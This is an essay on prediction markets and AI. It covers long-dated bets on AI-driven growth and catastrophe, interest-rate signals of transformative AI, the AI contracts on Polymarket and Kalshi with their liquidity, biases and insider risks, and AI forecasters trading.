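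A trader doesn't have to hold a bet until it is settled. Hanson pointed out in 1990 that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds, knowing they can sell them. But he conceded that less news arrives per year on a question that takes a long time to settle, so an informed trader earns less from it. Someone might also hold a price at the wrong level and wait for impatient opponents to quit at a loss. His remedies included linking distant questions to nearer ones through conditional bets and keeping the stakes in productive investments. In Hanson's story in *Extropy*, the winning coupons pay 7 percent interest, and he allowed for coupons payable in shares or mutual funds.

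### Interest on open positions

Kalshi has adopted a version of that idea. It began paying interest on both cash and open positions at 4.05 percent, and the rate was 3.50 percent in December 2026. If cash earns 4 percent elsewhere, a trader earning 3.50 percent gives up only half a percentage point a year, which shrinks the 18-cent error in the five-year example to between 2 and 3 cents. Only US users with an average monthly balance of $250 or more are eligible. Kalshi can also change the rate at any time, so buyers of a five-year contract can't count on it.

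Polymarket is more selective. In March 2026 it paid 4 percent on thirteen political and geopolitical markets, such as the 2028 presidential election, to "keep long-term pricing accurate". None of the thirteen was about AI, so the payments did not reduce the distortion in the prices of distant AI contracts.

Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem* gives an example from sport. With nine months to go, Polymarket had the Seattle Seahawks at 10.5 percent to win the next Super Bowl, and Kalshi had them at 8.5 percent. If Kalshi's price was right, someone who paid 89.5 cents for "no" on Polymarket could expect 91.5 cents back, a return of 2.2 percent. Treasury bills would have returned about 3.3 percent over the same nine months, so correcting Polymarket's price wasn't worthwhile.

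Quantcha, which sells trading tools, also found that $30,000 would have bought every "no" offer on Polymarket's Seahawks market. In a market that did pay interest, it took roughly $600,000 to move the price of JD Vance winning the presidency by a tenth of a point. Interest can't explain all of that difference, because far more people want to bet on a presidential election than on one football team.

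Lower collateral requirements would help too. *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Kalshi plans to offer margin trading on some of its contracts. *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a request to let a few large traders post less than the full price. If such a trader had to put up a fifth of the price, the 18-cent error would shrink to about 4 cents even without interest. But the price may first move further in the wrong direction, and the trader must then find more cash or sell at a loss.

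Metaculus avoids the problem because its forecasters don't lock up any money. This is an advantage, for questions that settle many years from now, over an exchange that pays no interest.

### Bets on extreme abundance

Interest does not help when the event being bet on would change what money is worth. Hanson admitted in 1990 that hardly anyone would bet that technology would soon make money unimportant to everyone, even if they firmly expected it.

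A wager agreed in August 2026 shows how people now try to get round the difficulty of distant payoffs. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The bet is on whether, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person will rise within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on "yes". The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 on "no", of which $200,000 was Ho's. The break-even probability of "yes" is therefore 60/(60 + 240), or 20 percent.

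Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recession. The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics later include AI systems. The bet settles as soon as a quarter qualifies, and all payments rise with consumer prices.

Adjusting for inflation does not account for the winners being richer when they collect. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. On that assumption, if the winners are 15 percent richer when they collect, their $240,000 is worth about $209,000 to them, and their break-even probability rises only from 20 to 22 percent. If they collected after their incomes had quadrupled, it would rise to 50 percent. An early trigger therefore keeps the distortion small. The distortion may not apply to MacAskill at all, because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks,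 which might need money more in such a world.

The stakes are not in escrow, so the bettors can keep their money invested, but they must rely on each other's honour for more than seven years. The 20 percent is also a figure that five people negotiated, not an open-market price. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, sided with Moll.

Stakes that grow with the economy are another solution. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, bet Barnett that real gross world product would not exceed 130 percent of its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. *Explosive Growth Bet*, published on Bet On It, sets the stakes at $2,000 against $500, both in S&P 500 shares bought in July 2023, because $2,000 in cash would be trivial if Barnett were right. The break-even probability is again 20 percent. Caplan expects shortages of resources, slow distribution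 and above all regulation to hold growth back. The shares would preserve the value of the winnings only if listed companies captured their part of the growth.

### Bets on catastrophe

A bet on human extinction has a worse defect, because whoever buys "no" wins in every future where anyone can collect. The price of "no" therefore depends on interest rates and hardly at all on the risk of extinction. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that this is largely why neither Polymarket nor Kalshi lists such a market.

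Partial collapse is easier to bet on. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet with Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is 16.7 percent. But no money changes hands if either man dies before the bet is settled, so Karnofsky can't collect on a disaster that kills one of them.

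Nobody can collect on a bet after the end of the world, but the person predicting it can be paid in advance. In January 2017 Caplan (2017) paid the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If it has, Yudkowsky will have had the use of the $100 without repaying anything.

Doubling money in thirteen years takes a real return of 5.5 percent a year, so Caplan regards this mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. The break-even depends heavily on the rate. If savings earn r a year after inflation, the two sides are even when

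p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2

where p is the chance of doom before 2030. At 2 percent interest, p is 35 percent. At 5 percent interest, it is 6 percent.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan. Another commenter noted that Caplan also bears the risk that Yudkowsky won't pay. Yudkowsky warned against treating the bet as a firm forecast, because he had proposed it partly as a joke about Caplan's habit of winning bets.

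Later that year, Hanson offered to bet Caplan $10,000 at even odds that people in a survey would credit articulate, expressive robot characters with capacities such as pain and desire. Caplan declined, partly because survey answers predict little about behaviour (Econlib, 2017). He offered to bet instead that no country of more than ten million people would ever give any AI the right to quit its job. Since there was no date on which Caplan could be declared the winner, he suggested that Hanson pay him immediately and be repaid at agreed odds if a country did so while both were alive.

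### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson's answer to the extinction problem is to trade something that stays valuable until just before the disaster. In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and a resident crew of experts. People would buy and sell tickets to stay there on a given date. If traders thought a catastrophe was more likely around that date, they would pay more for the ticket.

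Refuge ticket prices also move with interest rates and general wealth. In a later version, Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson pairs each refuge with a nearby resort that is equally plain but offers little protection. The measure of danger is then the number of resort tickets people will trade for one refuge ticket. He estimates that a shelter for 36 people, stocked for four years, would cost $2 million.

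Some tickets would be valid only if a government adopted a certain policy, such as Hanson's example of a geo-engineering programme, and others only if it did not. If refuge tickets traded for fewer resort tickets among those valid with the programme than among those valid without it, that would suggest speculators thought the programme made disaster less likely.

The price of refuge tickets reflects the risk of only some kinds of disaster. *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that the tickets are useful only if shelters help, holders have time to reach them, and people still honour the tickets. Hanson thought a substantial chance of admission would be enough for useful prices. But if a hostile AI could reach people in any shelter, the tickets would be no use against it, so their price would not reflect that danger, however likely it became.

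*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* raises a different objection, this one to Hanson's expectation that markets will correct themselves. People who overestimate the risk of extinction gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster comes, so the traders left in the market would tend to be complacent. The essay proposes betting instead on near misses, such as close passes by meteors or the rate of biotechnology accidents, because these recur and traders lose money whether they guess too high or too low.

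### What interest rates imply about AI

Ordinary financial prices may already contain a forecast of catastrophe. The Overcoming Bias post *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* discusses an estimate, based on such prices, of a 1.7 percent chance each year of a shock that destroys at least 15 percent of value, or 57 percent over fifty years. The implied chance of extinction is tiny. One commenter objected that traders price extreme risks on the assumption that they can sell before the shock hits.

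In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied a similar idea to AI, using real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In a standard model of saving, the rate is roughly

r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1, growth of 2 percent and no extinction risk, the real rate is 3 percent. If people expect growth of 15 percent, it rises to 16 percent. If they expect ordinary growth and a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction, it rises to 8.

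The prospect of either abundance or doom thus raises the rate, because both make saving less attractive. Since long-term real rates were low in 2023, the three concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years. A person who expects doom doesn't need a payout afterward, because they can borrow and spend now, much as Yudkowsky did with Caplan's $100. Someone who expects other investors to change their minds can bet against long-term bonds and profit if bond prices fall.

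The conclusion depends on investors having thought about AI at all. A trader who knows better can't move a market worth trillions of dollars, and makes money only if other investors change their minds before the loan is due. Growth and interest rates are also only loosely linked in practice. If the gains from AI go to a few owners while most people fear for their jobs, those people may save more, which would keep rates low even as a boom approached. Rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as government borrowing, so a later increase would not by itself show that investors had changed their minds.

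## AI questions on Polymarket and Kalshi, 2024 to 2026

AI is a small subject on the real-money exchanges. Dan Schwarz surveyed Polymarket and Kalshi for the magazine Asterisk (2026) and found dozens of markets on AI, with $25 million of trading on which company would have the top model on a given date. Sport accounts for about 90 percent of the money traded on Kalshi, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for more than 80 percent on Polymarket. Schwarz set up Google's current internal prediction market, was chief technology officer of Metaculus, and now runs FutureSearch, a startup that sells AI forecasts. He calls himself an optimist about prediction markets, though his company competes with them.

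### What people can bet on

The AI contracts mostly concern leaderboards and company news. The table gives a sample, with the money traded up to the date shown. The January figures come from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that lists event contracts. The later ones come from three Polymarket pages: *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* and *Anthropic IPO by __?*. An IPO (initial public offering) is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most things people can.

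| Contract | Date | Money traded by then | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top AI model in January 2026 | January 2026 | $1.12 million | Gemini 3 Pro, 97% |
| Best AI on 24 January | January 2026 | $882,000 | Gemini, 99% |
| Best AI at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | $509,000 | Gemini, 51% |
| When OpenAI will achieve AGI | January 2026 | $507,000 | Before 2030, 40% |
| *New York Times* wins its OpenAI lawsuit | January 2026 | $40,000 | Yes, 61% |
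| Best AI model at the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | June 2026 | $11,600 | Anthropic, 67% |
| Anthropic's valuation at its IPO | 4 November 2026 | $319,000 | $1.5 to $1.75 trillion, 65.5% |
| Date of Anthropic's IPO | 5 November 2026 | $6.48 million | By 31 December, 68% |

By January, people had bet $882,000 on who would lead on a single day, although the answer was practically known, and $509,000 on the year-end contract, whose answer was still open. Of these contracts, the AGI one comes closest to a question a policymaker might ask, but its price has the distortions of long-dated contracts.

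Contracts on companies can help people interpret news. When the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company had no public share price, so Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* looked at Polymarket. The market's odds of Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90 to 76 percent, then recovered to 83. Traders evidently expected little lasting harm. In May, investors valued the company at $965 billion.

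### How a leaderboard settles a bet

Many of the best-model contracts settle on Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* reproduces the rules for Polymarket's year-end contract. The winner is the company whose model ranks highest on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 December. The rules use the ranking without "style control", an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, so a model can raise its rank by writing longer or better-looking ones. Ties are broken first by Arena score and then by alphabetical order of company name.

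Good Judgment Open, a reputation platform, has posted nearly the same question, *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025). It also uses the rankings on Arena's text leaderboard, but as of 13 November, and it breaks any remaining tie by the number of votes. A new model released in the seven weeks between the two dates could make a different company the right answer to each question, so a gap between the two forecasts would not show that either was wrong. Polymarket's own contracts also differ on ties. Under the rules Polymarket Explorer gives for *Will Mistral have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?*, a tie for first place is enough to win.

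Schwarz thinks these markets are too poor in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. Kalshi's weekly contracts end too soon to affect a decision, and he says AI experts don't regard Arena as a credible measure, because it counts votes instead of scoring models on tasks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena also earns about $100 million a year from paid evaluations. If the labs it ranks are among the customers, the rankings that settle these bets come from a company those labs pay.

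One Kalshi market meets part of Schwarz's objection. *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes nine company contracts that settle on LiveBench's coding average, a score on programming tasks that LiveBench regularly rewrites so that models cannot memorise the answers. In late August traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, whose model led by two points. An eight-member panel gave Anthropic a median chance of only 35 percent and OpenAI 36.7 percent. It also gave a 9.5 percent chance to a company Kalshi had not listed, in which case all nine "yes" contracts pay nothing.

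Anyone who trusted the panel could have bought "no" on Anthropic for about 40 cents and expected 65 cents back on average. The traders may have known better than the panel, but there may also have been too few of them to close the gap between the price and the panel's forecast, since nobody was bidding for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu.

### Thin trading

Liquidity can vary widely even within one popular market. On 5 November, Polymarket offered "yes" on an Anthropic IPO by 31 December at 69.2 cents and "no" at 33.6. Buying "no" at 33.6 cents amounts to selling "yes" at 66.4, so the spread between the buying and selling prices was 2.8 cents. For an IPO by 23 November, "yes" cost 62 cents and "no" cost 65, so "yes" sold for 35 cents and the spread was 27. Traders had put $1.59 million into the December date and $13,030 into the November one. Polymarket displayed the chance for 23 November as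 49 percent, but that was only the midpoint between 35 and 62.

The "Yes" price for 23 November was also inconsistent with the one for 25 November, which was a cent lower at 61 cents. The later contract should cost at least as much, because it pays whenever the earlier one does and in some other cases too. Traders couldn't remove the inconsistency through arbitrage, because nobody was offering more than 35 cents for the earlier contract.

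Contracts on the best model can be much thinner. Polymarket's year-end contract had attracted 89 traders by June. A 10 percent profit on every dollar traded in it would have been about $1,160, which is not much for months of following AI releases. On the Mistral contract, people had traded $1,008 by May, and Polymarket Explorer listed its liquidity as $3,952. If that figure counts all the offers in the order book, a bet of less than $4,000 would have used up every offer on one side.

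Schwarz tested whether markets with more trading have more accurate prices. He started with about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to March 2026, removed subjects he considered never useful, such as sport and cryptocurrency prices, and ended up with 6,797 potentially useful markets. He scored their prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, those with higher volume tended to be more accurate. He found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. He suggests that the busiest short markets may be on entertaining subjects that attract uninformed traders, or that a few people betting thousands of dollars each may account for much of the volume.

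Traders choose which markets to bet in, so the long markets that drew the most money may also have been easier to forecast. Still, the result is a problem for AI markets, because the daily and monthly contracts that attract money are the kind in which money made no detectable difference. More money might help the longer contracts, but Polymarket's year-end contract had drawn very little. The 2024 House district markets, which were short and thinly traded, did worse than a poll-based model.

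### Traders' biases

Prices can also be off in predictable ways. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Nam Anh Le of the National Economics University in Vietnam used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate how far prices need correcting. Le fitted the equation

logit(P) = a + b × logit(p)

where p is the price, P is the actual chance of the event, and logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. When a is close to zero, a value of b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 percent, and a value below 1 means that they are too extreme.

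The correction depends on the subject and on how long the market has left before it closes. A Kalshi price of 75 cents corresponded to an actual chance of about 89 percent in politics and 69 percent in weather. The average b rises from 0.99 in the last hour before closing to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Traders' reluctance to lock up money would produce the same rise. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in b between groups of trades is noise.

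Le has no category for AI, and technology launches on Polymarket fall under "Other". If AI contracts behaved like the average contract, a 20-cent price more than a month ahead would mean a 14 percent chance, and a 70-cent price would mean 75 percent. The downward adjustment for long shots fits the *PNAS* study's finding that platforms overestimate the chances of technology events.

Large trades were not better calibrated than small ones, although economists usually expect them to carry the most information. In Kalshi's political markets, b was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. The difference was not robust on Polymarket, and Le says the pattern still needs explaining. Clinton and Huang concluded from the 2024 election markets that traders often reacted to each other rather than to news. Such trading can raise volume without adding new information to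 the price, which might partly explain why Schwarz found no benefit from volume in short markets.

### Does sports betting help?

Shayne Coplan, who runs Polymarket, has called it "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now", and Tarek Mansour, who runs Kalshi, describes prediction markets as "quintessential truth machines". Both companies profit from more trading. Schwarz, who has an opposing interest, replies that neither exchange has shown that it beats older forecasting methods. He could not test this because too few of the exchanges' questions matched those on Manifold and Metaculus.

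Hanson expects sports bettors to lower costs for useful markets. In the Cato Institute interview, he compares the bettors to hot dog buyers, who make bread cheaper for someone who wants a ham sandwich. If he is right, useful markets should do better as the exchanges grow.

Schwarz's figures only partly support this. Trading in useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and was about $466 million in early 2026. Over the same period, trading per market fell from a median of $81,000 to $42,000 and from an average of $2.3 million to $1 million. Dividing the totals by the averages implies that the number of useful markets roughly doubled, from about 230 a month to about 470. Exchanges seem to find it easier to list useful questions, as Hanson's argument suggests, but traders have not put more money into them. Accuracy in these markets improved until early 2025 but has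 not improved since.

An election is a high starting point for such a comparison, and Hanson gave no timetable. Schwarz also concedes that sports bettors may eventually move on to more useful questions. He used entertaining markets to attract people to Google's internal exchange, as Google had done with an earlier exchange in 2005.

### Insiders

Schwarz notes that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. He thinks insiders probably have decisively better information on most short-term questions, so what looks like a discovery by the market may only be private information becoming public.

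Most evidence of insider trading concerns subjects other than AI. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) sorted 12,355 Polymarket accounts, or wallets, that had bet on long shots. It classed 556 as potential insiders and identified 152 suspicious wallets in markets on military events. Betting patterns can justify suspicion but can't prove what a wallet's owner knew.

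Hanson welcomes insiders because their trades make prices more accurate. In the Cato Institute interview, he says that US regulators restricted insider trading in shares because they cared more about getting people to buy shares than about accurate prices. The rules don't work very well, since on average half of the price movement from a company announcement happens before the announcement.

Hanson accepts that organisations have some legitimate secrets, and would let them protect those secrets with contracts and theft law. But he wants the same policy for markets as for journalism. If Congress forbids officials to trade because they might reveal secrets, it should also forbid them to talk to reporters. By extension, an AI lab could dismiss an employee who bet on a launch date, just as it could dismiss one who leaked the date to a newspaper, and nobody would need to ban the market.

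The comparison is weaker where employees can influence the outcome. An engineer who has bet against a launch this month has a reason to delay it. Hanson answers that journalists and academics also change the world to have something to report. He adds that the problem is more visible in markets because they reward information more effectively, and so concedes that the temptation is stronger there.

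Justin Wolfers, who helped make the intellectual case for lifting restrictions on prediction markets, now has doubts. In *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026), he still credits markets with beating the polls in 2024. But he describes a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 by betting on words in the president's speeches. Wolfers argues that people will stay away if anyone they trade with might be that well informed, and "markets can simply stop working". He thinks sensible regulation can fix this.

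Hanson grants that insiders will drive some people out of the market. He compares the market to a poker table, where a player who can't spot the fool should leave, and says it will have fewer traders and more accurate prices.

An example shows when each of them is right. Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance, one trader in ten knows whether it will happen, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, 55 percent of traders will be buyers, and if it isn't, 45 percent will be. A market maker who wants to break even must therefore sell "yes" at 55 cents and buy it at 45. If half of the traders are insiders, the prices become 75 and 25 cents. Ordinary traders then lose an average of 25 cents on every contract, so more of them leave, which raises the proportion of insiders and widens the spread again. Eventually nobody trades, and the price never reflects what the insiders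 know.

Insiders improve prices, as Hanson says, as long as enough other people keep trading. If those other people left, his subsidised market maker would keep quoting prices at a sponsor's expense, but exchanges that make their money from traders have less reason to pay for this. The market on an Anthropic IPO by 23 November has a 27-cent spread, which matches the example if about a quarter of traders knew the IPO date. A lack of interest in that particular deadline would explain the spread equally well.

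Kalshi CEO Mansour argued that transparent trading helps expose insiders, at a time when US regulators and states were fighting over his industry (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's work partly supports him, since outsiders did find suspicious bets. But Polymarket lets people trade under pseudonyms, so finding a suspicious wallet does not identify its owner.

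### AI forecasters as traders and rivals

AIs can now be informed traders too. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, found that AI forecasters were still worse than the best human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November they equalled or beat top humans on conventional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI from the startup Preseen that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

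Such a profit is hard to reconcile with Mansour's talk of "truth machines", because Kalshi must have had many wrong prices. But arbitrage should work this way, with traders profiting from wrong prices and correcting them as they trade. The founder said that his AI had by then taken the easy money and that rivals with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

Cheap research should help thin markets most, because those markets offer traders little profit. FutureSearch's AI answered a test question about the common cold in five minutes for $8. Under Hanson's market scoring rule, a trader who correctly moves a price from 50 to 80 percent expects to earn 0.193b, where b is the market's liquidity parameter. To cover $8 of research, b must be about $42, which limits the sponsor's loss to $29. At that price, Hanson's subsidised markets would be affordable for almost any question.

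The sponsor could instead pay the $8 and ask the AI. Schwarz predicts that people will be consulting chatbots such as Claude before the exchanges build a serious information service. Chatbots can also explain their reasoning and answer follow-up questions.

Astral Codex Ten argues that prediction markets will still be useful when AIs disagree, or when people suspect one of bias. People can then believe the AI that wins money from the others, and the price combines all their opinions. But if only well-informed AIs are left, they will have no poorly informed traders to profit from, so someone would still have to subsidize the market.

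AI forecasters also use market prices as evidence. In August, FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic complete its IPO* cited a Polymarket price of over 70 percent for a listing in October. Anthropic did not list that month. One miss at that probability is weak evidence of a bad forecast, but an AI that bases its forecast partly on the market price has less new information to add when it trades.

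These forecasters do worst on AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did solve one. Some experts see no real pattern in these misses. If there is one, prices on AI milestones may be too low, and AI traders who share the error would put more money behind it. Some of the people who could correct the prices work at AI labs, where they can be fired for betting on what they know.
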